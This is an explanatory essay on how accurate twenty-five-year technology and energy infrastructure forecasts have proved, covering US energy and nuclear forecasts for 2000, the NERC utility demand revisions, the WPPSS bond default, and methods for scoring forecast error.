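# How well twenty-five-year forecasts of technology infrastructure have held up

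## What a twenty-five-year forecast is and how it can be scored

A long-range infrastructure forecast estimates how much people will use a network or a machine decades later. It might predict the electricity a country will consume, the number of cars on a motorway, the number of calls on a telephone system, or the computing power a given sum will buy. Governments, utilities and companies have published such forecasts for generations, and many of the dates they covered have now passed. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of American energy forecasts, defines a long-term forecast as one that looks more than two decades ahead.

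### Why planners look so far ahead

Infrastructure takes years to build and then stays in use for decades. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, lists coal-fired power stations, transmission lines, gas liquefaction plants and petrol stations among the assets built to last for many decades. American regulators first license a nuclear reactor for 40 years. Highway engineers commonly size a new road for the traffic they expect about 20 years after it opens, and manufacturers design undersea cables for about 25 years of service. If a utility commits today to a power station that takes eight years to build and then runs steadily for forty, half of the station's output will go to customers more than 28 years from now.

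Some governments have required long-range planning by law. A 1970 California law required the state's Resources Agency to keep a plan for power-station sites covering at least twenty years, according to the California State Archives' *Inventory of the California Energy Commission Records* (2000). The state's Energy Commission, which began work in 1975, forecast electricity needs five, ten and twenty years ahead.

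Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run internet services and AI models, fit this pattern only in part. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimates that a data centre can be running in two to three years. For Europe, the IEA puts construction at one to two years. A new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. Owners replace the servers after a few years, while the line and the power station remain. A long forecast therefore matters less to the company that builds the data centre than to the utility that has to supply it and to the utility's other customers, who may go on paying for the line if the data centre closes. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that this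 mismatch in build times could raise electricity prices in some places.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and targets

A forecast in the strict sense is a claim about what will happen. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if certain assumptions held, and its author need not believe them. A scenario describes one possible future, usually as one of several and usually without a probability. A target is a future that somebody wants. Writers often mix these terms. Paltsev distinguishes predictions from projections, notes that people use the two words interchangeably, and then uses "forecast" and "outlook" as synonyms for "scenario".

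Californian planning in the early 1970s offers examples of nearly every kind. The state's private utilities forecast that electricity demand would double every ten years and that they would need 60 to 70 new nuclear plants of 1,000 megawatts each, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Celebrating Four Decades of Energy Innovation* (2015). Mooz and Mow (1972) made conditional projections in *California's Electricity Quandary*, a study for the research institute RAND, for five futures in which demand grew by 3.8 to 6.3 per cent a year, against a past trend of 8.9 per cent. They also forecast that demand would be below both the past trend and the utilities' figures. In the third volume of the same study, Doctor, Anderson and colleagues (1972) proposed a target of holding the state's electricity use in 2000 more than 60 per cent below the level the utilities' projections implied, through better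 insulation, more efficient lighting, taxes and penalty rates.

People sometimes treat targets as forecasts. Soon after the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon announced a plan to end American oil imports by 1980, which included a graph of the path to zero. Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time, describe the graph as a sketch in support of a policy, with little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

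Scenarios are harder to judge. The 2025 edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* has three main scenarios. Two set starting conditions, including the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and follow where these lead. The third maps a path to net zero emissions by 2050. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) states that none of them is a forecast. In a 2020 set of answers about its *World Energy Outlook 2020*, the agency said the Outlook had never been one. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* points out that headline writers still treated the 2025 Current Policies Scenario as a forecast. AEI, a Washington think tank, accepts the agency's distinction but adds that a scenario must be somewhat plausible to be of practical use.

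When a publisher presents one scenario as central and readers plan around it, it seems fair to score that scenario as a forecast, as long as the scorer also checks which of its assumptions held. If the economy grew half as fast as the scenario assumed, for example, the error is weak evidence about the rest of the model. The same approach does not suit a path to net zero, because the world can depart from that path simply because governments did not do what it required.

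### Warnings that falsify themselves

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it and acted to avoid the problem it predicted. Craig and colleagues call this perhaps the most interesting way for a model to fail.

California may be a case where a warning changed the outcome. The utilities wanted a law that would speed up permits for nuclear plants, and the legislature passed one in 1974. But legislators had also seen RAND's findings and lived through the embargo, and the same act required energy standards for new buildings and appliances. It also moved demand forecasting from the utilities, which had a financial interest in high numbers, to the new Energy Commission. Over the next four decades, demand per person stayed flat in California while the national figure rose by half, according to a UC Davis School of Law account marking the act's anniversary. It is hard to tell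 how much of this was due to the warning, because the embargo would have changed behaviour anyway, and forecasts of energy use for the whole United States also came out far too high in those years.

Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions as a way to avoid self-defeat. An example is "If the state adopts no efficiency standards, demand will double in ten years", which is true or false regardless of what the legislature does. But if the state adopts the standards, nobody can score the prediction, because its condition wasn't met.

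### Measuring the error

Take an invented case. In 1975 a utility forecasts sales of 200 units in 2000, and in 2000 it sells 100. The horizon, the number of years between the making of the forecast and its target date, is 25. The outturn, the value that someone later measured, is 100. Dividing the forecast by the outturn gives the error ratio, here 2: the forecast was twice too high. The growth-rate error is the natural logarithm of the error ratio divided by the horizon:

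ln(200 ÷ 100) ÷ 25 = 0.693 ÷ 25 = 0.0277, or about 2.8 percentage points a year.

Suppose sales stood at 50 in 1975. The utility then expected growth of about 5.5 per cent a year and got about 2.8 (both compounded continuously). After one year the forecast is less than 3 per cent too high, a gap that a mild winter could explain. After ten years it is 32 per cent too high, and after 25 it is double. The error compounds just as the growth does:

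| Growth-rate error (points a year) | Error ratio after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 3.49 |

Mooz and Mow's growth rates show the same thing. Over 25 years, demand grows to 2.5 times its starting level at 3.8 per cent a year, 4.6 times at 6.3 per cent, and 8.4 times at the old trend of 8.9 per cent.

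The logarithm treats errors in both directions alike. Over twenty-five years, forecasts of 200 and 50 against an outturn of 100 have growth-rate errors of plus and minus 2.8 points, whereas plain percentages would make the first 100 per cent too high and the second only 50 per cent too low. Dividing by the horizon lets a scorer compare a 15-year forecast with a 30-year one, but it also makes long forecasts look slightly better, since it spreads a single mistake, such as a wrong figure for the starting year, over more years. A scorer also needs the ratio of forecast to outturn, because a utility that built for the forecast of 200 owns twice the plant it needs, however small the annual error looks.

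Bias is the tendency of a set of forecasts to err in one direction. Averaging the growth-rate errors with their signs measures bias, while averaging their sizes, ignoring the signs, measures accuracy. If five forecasts are 3 percentage points too high and five are 3 points too low, the set has no bias, but a planner who relied on any one of them would still be badly wrong.

Whether an error counts as large also depends on how hard the forecast was to make, so scorers compare the forecast with a naive baseline, a simple rule that anyone could have applied. If sales in the invented case had grown by 7 per cent a year before 1975, continuing that rate would give 271 in 2000, a growth-rate error of 4.0 points. The utility's poor forecast has a smaller error than that baseline. It only ties with the rule "sales will stay at 50", which errs by 2.8 points in the other direction. A scorer who chooses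 the baseline after seeing the outcome can therefore make the same forecaster look skilled or useless.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent intervals, about nine outcomes in ten should fall inside them, and checking this requires a large number of forecasts. The gap between a high and a low scenario has no stated probability, so it is not a prediction interval. It may also leave out important sources of error. For instance, according to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), the agency's scenarios all use the same paths for population and economic growth, so the spread between them does not allow for errors in either.

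A good score is only limited evidence that a forecasting model is reliable. One American energy study from 1963 was nearly exact for 1980 only because faster growth than forecast in the 1960s offset slower growth in the 1970s, and its forecast for 2000 was well off. Craig and colleagues also cite four conditions from Hodges and Dewar that a model must meet before anyone can place high confidence in its predictions: the system it describes must be observable, ample and accurate data must exist, the system's structure must stay constant over time, and that structure must also stay constant when conditions outside the model change. Models of satellite orbits meet all four, but models of energy demand over several decades fail the last two, so one that did well between 1975 and 2000 deserves only modest trust for the next 25 years.

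### Why old forecasts teach less than one might hope

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examines the record of forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser found a few studies that had scored large collections of forecasts, and he commissioned another from the team with the most transparent methods. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them, and gave seven reasons.

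The first obstacle to scoring a forecast is vague wording. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. By contrast, a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would reach 370,000 megawatts in 2000 is easy to score. Other forecasts are precise, but the data to check them are missing. The scorers had to guess from figures for other years when they checked a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000.

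Most long-range forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their results hard to judge. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50 per cent confidence and badly if she claimed 90. Few exercises allow a comparison with a baseline, so a forecaster can appear skilled by making easy predictions. Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever went back to check them. His last two reasons are that one cannot say why one method beat another without a randomised trial or something like it, and that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones a reader now has to make for their scores to be a guide.

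Infrastructure forecasts avoid some of these problems. Kilowatt-hours and vehicle counts are precise, public bodies keep measuring them, and a long series of past data supplies a baseline even if the forecaster offered none. But the forecasts still lack probabilities, and the problem of cause remains. Forecasters may also have incentives to skew their numbers. The California utilities stood to gain from high forecasts, and Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission as designed to sell nuclear power plants.

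Memory distorts the record further. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. Those who think it is possible list a few prescient forecasts, and those who doubt it list a few disasters. Both sides could cite the same book by H. G. Wells, who foresaw motorways and the age of the car about a century before Craig and colleagues wrote, but expected aircraft to have at most a marginal role by the end of the twentieth century.

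Agencies could fix this by keeping each forecast, its assumptions and the later measurement together, but few do. *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003) calls for more reviews of past forecasts, noting that forecasters rarely look back at their own work even though doing so would improve their methods. The California Energy Commission is a partial exception because it has checked its forecasts of peak demand back to 1988, but that covers only about half of a 25-year horizon.

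### The kinds of evidence

The surviving evidence comes in several forms, and they support different conclusions.

- Many forecasts of one quantity for one year, such as American energy use in 2000, can show whether a whole generation of forecasters leaned the same way. They share a single history, though. Fifty forecasts that missed the same oil embargo are closer to one observation than to fifty.
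- Successive editions of an official outlook show how error grows with the horizon and whether an agency corrects itself. Most of the horizons are shorter than 25 years.
- Traffic forecasts for particular roads, railways and airports offer many separate cases, which makes an estimate of bias firmer. But nobody can count the traffic on a road that a low forecast kept from being built.
- Case histories of telephone, mobile and internet forecasts can reveal how a forecaster reasoned. They cannot reveal how common a mistake was, since writers tend to pick the famous ones.
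- Backtests apply a forecasting rule to old data only and compare its output with later data. They yield error rates and prediction intervals in quantity. The researcher, however, knows which technologies lasted long enough to leave a data series.
- Collections of expert predictions cover the widest range of subjects and suffer most from vague wording. The political forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered, some of them 25 years ahead, largely avoid that fault.
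- Comparisons of several methods or institutions on the same target come nearest to an experiment, because everyone faced the same difficulty.

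## Energy and electricity forecasts for the year 2000

American energy forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s often chose 2000 as their end point because it was a round number. In 1979 the US Department of Energy summarised dozens of their forecasts. Craig and colleagues later marked the actual figure for 2000 on the department's graph, and it lay at the very bottom of the range. The exception they name is *Energy Strategy* (1976), an essay by Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain.

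Most of these forecasts concern primary energy, the energy a country takes in before power stations and refineries lose part of it in conversion. Starr's forecast is for electricity's share of primary energy, and the others are for the total. The usual unit is the exajoule (EJ), a million trillion joules. American writers of the time used the quad, a quadrillion British thermal units, which equals 1.055 EJ. Craig and colleagues put American use in 2000 at 103 EJ in their text and 105 on their graph. A summary from Berkeley Lab, where two of them worked, *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), also uses 105. The table uses 103; using 105 would lower each error ratio for total energy by about 2 per cent.

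| Forecast | Horizon (years) | Method | Forecast for 2000 | Outturn | Error ratio | Growth-rate error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963, medium case | 37 | Trends for separate uses, adjusted by judgement | 141 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.37 | +0.8 |
| Starr, 1960s | about 35 | Trend extrapolation | 50% | 33% | 1.52 | about +1.2 |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 28 | Trend extrapolation | 201 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.95 | +2.4 |
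| Dupree, 1975 | 25 | Earlier forecast, revised for higher prices and new policies | 172 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.67 | +2.1 |
| Lovins, 1976 | 24 | Sketch built up from end uses | 100 EJ | 103 EJ | 0.97 | −0.1 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 21 | Econometric model | 168 EJ | 103 EJ | 1.63 | +2.3 |

In the mid-1970s the United States used about 79 EJ of energy a year. A forecaster in 1975 who assumed no change would have been 23 per cent too low for 2000, while Dupree's 1975 forecast was 67 per cent too high. Assuming no change would also have been more accurate than Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast. The forecasts in the table are not a random sample, though, because Craig and colleagues chose them to illustrate methods.

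### Extending past growth

Dupree and West wrote the last official American forecast for 2000 before the oil embargo of 1973. Energy use had grown by roughly 3.6 per cent a year for about two decades, in step with gross domestic product (GDP), and they assumed this would continue. At that rate, energy use would rise from about 75 EJ to 201 EJ in 28 years, or to 2.7 times its initial level. It actually rose to about 1.4 times that level, growing by little more than 1 per cent a year.

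The Department of the Interior's forecast did not model the causes of energy demand, so it could not show what would happen if energy became expensive. Lovins complained that as late as 1972 the department and the Federal Power Commission had ignored both conservation and the effect of price on demand. In 1973, the Chase Manhattan Bank saw almost no room for energy savings because it assumed that the economy already used energy as efficiently as it could, which would mean that a country could use less energy only by producing less.

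Dupree revised the forecast in 1975 to allow for higher prices and new government policies. The new figure still implied growth of a little over 3 per cent a year, and the revision removed less than a third of the original forecast's excess over actual consumption in 2000.

The engineer Chauncey Starr made two extrapolations. In the first, he plotted energy use against gross national product, extended the straight line, and assumed that the economy would keep growing at its post-war rate. But economic growth slowed, and after 1973 energy use fell below the line. In the second, he observed that the share of primary energy going into power stations had risen for decades at a compound rate of 2.6 per cent a year. Continuing that trend to 2000 gives a share of 50 per cent, but the actual share was 33 per cent.

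Starr's curve would have reached 100 per cent, the highest possible share, in about 2027. According to Craig and colleagues, he did not consider where the rise would end. The California Energy Commission did consider the limit to growth in air conditioning in the 1970s. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had an air conditioner, so the commission expected little further growth from new owners. This reasoning was central to its correct conclusion that electricity demand would grow more slowly. Total electricity use for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999. The reasoning could still have failed if people had built much larger houses or kept them much cooler.

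### Two errors that cancelled in 1980

In 1963 Resources for the Future, then a new research organisation, published *Resources in America's Future*, which covered supply and demand for every major American resource from 1960 to 2000. The study took its economic assumptions mainly from government reports, worked out trends from the bottom up, and adjusted the results by professional judgement. It based some assumptions on the laws of thermodynamics, but most energy technologies were so far from their physical limits that those laws ruled out very little.

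As mentioned earlier, this study's figure for 1980 was nearly exact because its errors for the 1960s and the 1970s offset each other. Its medium case assumed steady growth. For example, with made-up rates, energy use multiplies by about 1.8 over twenty years if it grows 3 per cent a year throughout, or if it grows 4.2 per cent a year for ten years and then 1.8 per cent a year for ten.

Judged in 1980 on the level of energy use, the study would have looked excellent. But use was by then growing more slowly than the study assumed, and its forecast for 2000 was 37 per cent too high. Nearly all of that error arose after 1980, at about 1.6 percentage points a year. The table gives a lower figure, 0.8, because it spreads the error over 37 years. Hans Landsberg, the study's lead author, discussed the consequences of missing the embargoes in 1985. He wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time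 of writing", usually without realising it.

### Accurate prices and too much demand

The economists Hudson and Jorgenson made their forecast six years after the embargo, using a more elaborate method. An econometric forecaster collects past data on energy use, prices and income, then uses regression to estimate how much energy use changed with prices and with income. The forecaster then puts assumed future prices and incomes into the fitted equations.

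The two economists assumed that in 2000 crude oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in that year's dollars. Both figures were close to the actual averages. The model's forecast of 168 EJ was still more than 60 per cent too high.

Since the assumed prices came true, the error must lie in the equations or in some other input. Craig and colleagues do not report the economic growth that the model assumed, and slower growth may account for part of the gap. They attribute the error mainly to the equations, citing a study by Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner (Koomey co-wrote both works). Sanstad and colleagues found that for 1980 forecasts of this type to be correct for 2000, energy prices would have had to be several times higher than they were.

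A simple calculation shows why the necessary prices are so high. If a 1 per cent rise in price cuts demand by about 0.3 per cent, a moderate response assumed here for illustration, the price would have to be about five times as high to bring demand down from 168 EJ to 103 EJ. The real economy reached 103 EJ without such prices, so it must have responded in ways that the equations left out.

Sanstad and colleagues blame the models' treatment of technology. When energy becomes expensive, engineers design better engines and refrigerators, which remain in use after the price falls again. A model that assumes technical progress is fixed in advance misses this effect. Craig and colleagues add that the response to falling prices over short periods poorly predicts the response to decades of rising prices. Jorgenson later became a leading advocate of better representing technical change in such models.

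Elaborate models can also hide how much their results depend on a few assumptions. In the early 1980s Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, almost exactly reproduced the results of its multimillion-dollar study of future energy supply using some of the study's main input assumptions and a hand calculator. He concluded that the projections were opinion rather than credible scientific analysis. A useful review of a past forecast therefore separates errors in the inputs from errors in the model. In *Long-term energy projections*, Sohn (2007) tried to do this by comparing the world's use of coal, oil and gas in 2000 with projections from a 1981 model and looking to the main determinants of demand to explain the differences.

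### How the trend broke

Arab oil exporters imposed their embargo in 1973, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. The price increases spread to electricity and natural gas. *Low Energy Future for US* (Williams, 1985) reports that by 1983 the average retail price of electricity was nearly 60 per cent above its 1972 level after inflation, and natural gas cost 3.3 times as much as in 1972.

Consumers and firms responded by changing both their equipment and their habits. Lovins reported in 1976 that many factories had already cut their fuel cost per unit of output by tens of per cent, often with almost no investment, and that new cars went 27 per cent further on a gallon than 1974 models. Congress passed fuel-efficiency standards for cars in 1975. Williams found that Americans used 14 per cent less energy per head in 1983 than in 1973, while output per head was 11 per cent higher. Producing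 a dollar of output therefore took nearly a quarter less energy than a decade before.

High forecasts may have helped to slow the growth of electricity demand. Lovins described a loop in which utilities borrowed heavily to build large plants and raised prices to pay for them, which slowed the growth in demand that was meant to finance the next plants. Later prices fit this account. From 1981 to 1983 utilities saved money by burning less oil, but Williams explains that electricity still became more expensive because new coal and nuclear plants cost so much. Unlike the warnings in the previous section, which fail because people act to avoid the predicted outcome, these forecasts led utilities to prepare for growth in a way that made it less likely.

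Slower economic growth also held energy use down, but it seems to have mattered less than the fall in energy use per dollar of output. RMI, the energy institute that Lovins co-founded, put that fall at more than 35 per cent between 1973 and the late 1990s, or about 1.7 per cent a year. Figures in *A trip down the soft energy path*, Lovins's retrospective forty years after his essay, imply a fall of about 42 per cent from 1975 to 2000, or 2.2 per cent a year. Dupree and West overestimated growth in energy use by 2.4 percentage points a year. If they expected energy use to keep growing as fast as GDP, lower energy use per dollar explains roughly 70 to 90 per cent of their error, and slower economic growth explains the rest.

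Efficiency does not account for all of the fall, because energy per dollar also drops when a country makes less steel and sells more services. One group of Lovins's reviewers cited a comparison of the United States with five other industrial countries that traced about half of the differences in energy per dollar to what each economy produced.

The decline was also uneven. Oil prices crashed in 1985 and 1986, Congress stopped tightening the car standards, and RMI describes the decade to 1996 as a period of stagnant efficiency. *Remembering the Birth of Conservationism* (Bradley 2011) puts growth in energy use between 1986 and 2000 at nearly 2 per cent a year, which was still only a little over half the rate that Dupree and West had assumed. Cheap oil revived growth in energy use but did not restore the old relation between energy and output, so the shocks had caused a lasting break in trend.

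It would be unfair to blame a forecaster of 1963 or 1972 for not predicting the date of an embargo. Craig and colleagues think people could foresee that something like it might happen, as the oil company Shell did in its scenarios, but not that it would or when. But Dupree in 1975 and Hudson and Jorgenson in 1979 already knew about the embargo, and their forecasts were still more than 60 per cent too high. They underestimated how far the economy could adapt to it.

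### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that developed and promoted reactors, wrote its 1962 forecast at President Kennedy's request. Kennedy's *Letter to the Chairman, Atomic Energy Commission* (1962) already referred to "the great increase in power needs". The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote in the covering letter to its *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962) that he expected reactors to compete with other power stations by 1968 where fuel was expensive. He also called for more work on breeder reactors, which could use nearly all of the country's uranium instead of less than 1 per cent.

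To reach their figures, the commission's staff extended the historic growth rate of electricity demand, made optimistic assumptions about the cost of nuclear plants, and used their own judgement to give nuclear power a growing share of the market. Craig and colleagues reproduce the result as a graph without stating its values for 2000, so the table has no score for it. The same commission's later forecast, from 1972, put total American energy use in 2000 at 160 quads (169 EJ), according to a table by Lovins printed in the magazine Rain. That was 64 per cent too high, an error of 1.8 percentage points in the annual growth rate.

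The commission had reasons to want a high forecast. Since 1954 it had offered utilities loans of reactor fuel, research funding and use of its laboratories, as Holl, Anders and Buck recount in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (1986). Utilities shared its optimism and subsidised their own early reactors, often with considerable government help. But after the oil shocks, electricity demand grew by only a few per cent a year and nuclear plants did not become cheaper, and by the 1980s utilities had stopped ordering new ones.

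In the mid-1970s, Lovins combined recent projections from three federal agencies, the oil company Exxon and the electricity industry's trade association into a forecast of 450 to 800 U.S. reactors in 2000. The actual number was just over 100, so the forecast was four to eight times too high and overstated annual growth by about 6 to 8.5 percentage points. Lovins opposed nuclear power and had no reason to choose low figures, and one group that reviewed his essay found no other estimate of total energy use as high as the 160 quads in his composite. Still, even the lower figure of 450 reactors missed by far more than any forecast in the table.

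Forecasts of nuclear power were further off because they multiplied the errors in three estimates: total energy use, the share of energy that goes into electricity, and the share of electricity that comes from reactors. Someone who combined Dupree and West's total of 201 EJ with Starr's 50 per cent would have expected power stations to take in about 100 EJ, but they took in about 34. Forecasters also overstated the nuclear share, which made their estimates of the number of reactors even less accurate.

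Other countries had similar ambitions. Lovins wrote of thousands of reactors planned worldwide for "a few decades hence", but the world had fewer than 450 in 2000. He also reported that British officials spoke of an energy gap that only nuclear electricity could fill. The critic Walter Patterson replied that the officials' own data did not support the existence of the gap or the nuclear solution.

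### How far Lovins was right

Lovins started from what people wanted energy for. By his count, 58 per cent of the energy that reached American users in the 1970s provided heat and 38 per cent provided motion. He then reviewed what he called technical fixes, which save energy without changing how people live, such as insulation, better engines and the recovery of waste heat. He judged that these could roughly double the benefit from each unit of delivered energy by about the turn of the century. On that basis he drew a "soft path" in which primary energy use rose from 75 quads to about 95 in 2000 and then declined. He contrasted it with a "hard path" of ever more large power stations. In a footnote, he cautioned that the proportions in both paths were "only indicative and illustrative".

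Lovins forecast energy use of 95 quads (100 EJ) in 2000, 3 per cent below the actual figure of 103 EJ. He later put the gap at 4 per cent, or 0.8 per cent after adjusting for actual economic growth. However, his curve turned downward at the end of the century, while actual use rose from 87 EJ in 1990 to 103 EJ in 2000. He had also hoped that energy use per dollar would nearly halve by about the turn of the century, which did not happen until 2008.

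Lovins's forecast of the mix of energy sources was much further off. *A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Path* (Simard, 1978) gives the quantities in its summary of three reviews of his essay, all commissioned by a federal nuclear research division. The percentages that Craig and colleagues print for the actual mix add up to 114, because they list nuclear power at 22 per cent, the same figure as coal. The other three energy sources add up to 92 per cent, so the table uses 8 per cent for nuclear power.

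| Source | Lovins's sketch for 2000 (quads) | Share of his total | Actual share in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 35 | 37% | 63% |
| Coal | 25 | 26% | 22% |
| Renewable ("soft") sources | 35 | 37% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0% | 8% |

His figure for renewable energy was about five times too high, a growth-rate error of nearly 7 percentage points a year, as large as the nuclear industry's. One of the consultancies that Simard summarises had called the figure "highly improbable" and cited forecasts of 4 to 6 per cent, which were nearly right.

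Lovins replies that he described a path the country could take, not one it would take. He says the growth of renewables depended on "aggressive support", and that federal policy was largely hostile in 32 of the following 40 years. He also admits that he wrongly thought natural gas was scarce, as most people did in 1976, and so planned for coal to fill the gap until renewables were ready. Federal law then kept gas out of power stations from 1978 to 1987, and coal mining more than doubled.

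This defence is reasonable, but it weakens Lovins's claim to credit for the total. The soft path combined efficiency and renewable energy in a single package and assumed a national commitment to both. If hostile policy excuses his error on the supply mix, his total was about right for a country that followed only part of the plan. Bradley, a free-market critic, attributes the near match to a decade without growth in demand, after which the country went back to using more energy from conventional fuels. Lovins understood better than most forecasters how much energy Americans could save, but a rough sketch that came within 3 per cent of the actual total must also have been partly lucky.

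Experts of the time disagreed about the quality of the work. In the early 1980s Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade the major studies of the previous decade from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, while those who favoured conservation and renewables gave it an A minus. Craig and colleagues, who report the survey, note that the grades for quality followed the graders' own views. The grades would therefore have given a planner little help in deciding which forecast to trust.

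Lovins was not quite alone. In June 1976 the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, under the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, expected 101 to 126 quads in 2000 and thought the lower end more likely, as Lovins reported. The lower end is 107 EJ, within 4 per cent of the actual figure. The institute assumed a much more modest conservation programme than Lovins did and relied largely on changes in population and the economy.

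Other forecasters were also lowering their estimates. One of the reviews that Simard summarises averaged estimates from various sources and got 118.8 quads, or 125 EJ, about 22 per cent too high. In the table that Rain printed, Lovins sorted forecasts by how respectable they seemed, and the figure he labelled conventional wisdom fell from 160 quads in 1972 to 140 in 1974, 124 in 1976 and about 100 in 1978. However, he picked the entries himself, and Hudson and Jorgenson were still forecasting 159 quads, or 168 EJ, in 1979. Even so, many forecasters had lowered their figures within six years of the embargo, when planners still had more than twenty years to prepare for 2000.

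## Official electricity and energy outlooks compared year after year

The forecasts for 2000 show how far off a generation of forecasters was. When an institution updates its forecast every year, readers can also compare editions to see whether it corrected its mistakes, how long that took, and how error grew with the horizon. Demographers call forecasters' slowness to take in new information "assumption drag". O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, see it in the oil price forecasts of the early 1980s. Most analysts expected prices to keep rising after 1980, but by 1986 prices had fallen to less than half their 1981 level.

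### The utilities' ten-year forecasts

Since 1974 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, has collected ten-year demand forecasts from American utilities and published the total each year. Nelson, Peck and Uhler found in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (1989) that by the late 1980s the forecasts had proved too high, and that NERC had lowered the expected growth rate every year. On a graph, each forecast starts near the latest actual figure and climbs more gently than the one before. The lines spread out like the ribs of a fan, with actual demand below them.

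The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) published the expected growth rates from 1977 onwards in *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*.

| Year of forecast | Expected growth (% a year) | Implied rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 | 74% |
| 1978 | 5.2 | 66% |
| 1979 | 4.7 | 58% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 48% |
| 1981 | 3.4 | 40% |
| 1982 | 3.0 | 34% |
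| 1983 | 2.8 | 32% |

In the 1980s demand grew by about 3 per cent a year. At that rate it rises by 34 per cent in ten years, so a forecast of 5.7 per cent annual growth overestimates demand in the tenth year by about 30 per cent. The utilities cut their growth forecast by roughly half a percentage point a year and did not reach 3 per cent until 1982, nine years after the oil embargo.

Every revision was downward. An unbiased forecaster should revise upwards about as often as downwards, because new information is as likely to raise a forecast as to lower it. By 1979 or 1980, after several cuts in a row, planners had reason to expect another.

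*NERC summary load forecasts*, a report on the editions of 1974 to 1983, attributes the forecast errors to an unexpected economic slowdown and the industry's handling of electricity prices. Either prices stayed high longer than the utilities expected, which would be a wrong input, or customers reacted to them more strongly than the utilities assumed, which would be a fault in the forecasting method. The total alone cannot show which it was.

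The utilities then cut their forecasts too far. By 1989 they expected growth of only 1.9 per cent a year, although demand had recently been growing at about 3 per cent. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, notes that after 1987 they raised the forecast each year by little more than the amount by which demand had just exceeded it, so the expected growth rate stayed near 2 per cent. Hudson suggests that the utilities had a motive to forecast slightly low, because regulators had made it risky to commit to large plants that might prove unnecessary, and a low forecast reduced the pressure to build them. Twenty years earlier, the Californian utilities had an incentive to forecast high.

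Two per cent was about right for the next decade, as electricity sales grew by a little over 2 per cent a year between 1993 and 2002. Hudson had also doubted NERC's claim that peak demand had an 80 per cent chance of growing by 0.7 to 2.9 per cent a year from 1991 to 2001. Sales growth, a rough proxy for growth in peak demand, fell well inside that range, although one success is little evidence of whether the range was the right width.

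In 2004 a magazine article accused NERC of consistently underestimating growth. A reply in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* objected that forecasters assume average temperatures, while the recorded peak depends on the actual weather. A hot summer can therefore make a sound forecast look too low, so anyone scoring forecasts of peak demand has to correct for temperature first.

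### The Washington Public Power Supply System

Even if a utility lowers its forecast every year, it cannot easily scale back a reactor that is half built. The best-known example is the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency that built power stations for utilities in the Pacific Northwest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* reports that the region's electricity demand had grown by 7 per cent a year for twenty years, helped by abundant hydropower. At that rate, demand doubles about every ten years. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters assumed this growth would continue and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s.

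The agency began five nuclear plants and paid for them partly with municipal bonds. After the energy shocks of the mid-1970s, demand fell far short of the forecasts, and the agency finished only one of the five. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, the largest public bond failure in American history. The bonds immediately lost nearly 90 per cent of their value. Settlements took another decade, and some households in the region still pay for the unfinished reactors in their electricity bills.

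An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes only part of the failure to the forecast. It also defends using past growth rates in principle, because a utility that builds too little risks blackouts. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed demand in California above the level grid operators had planned for, and they ordered power cuts on two days. Nearly half a million people lost power. In the Pacific Northwest, however, the agency had committed to five large plants based on one growth rate, and it had no cheap way to stop when that rate changed.

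### The Annual Energy Outlook and its hidden errors

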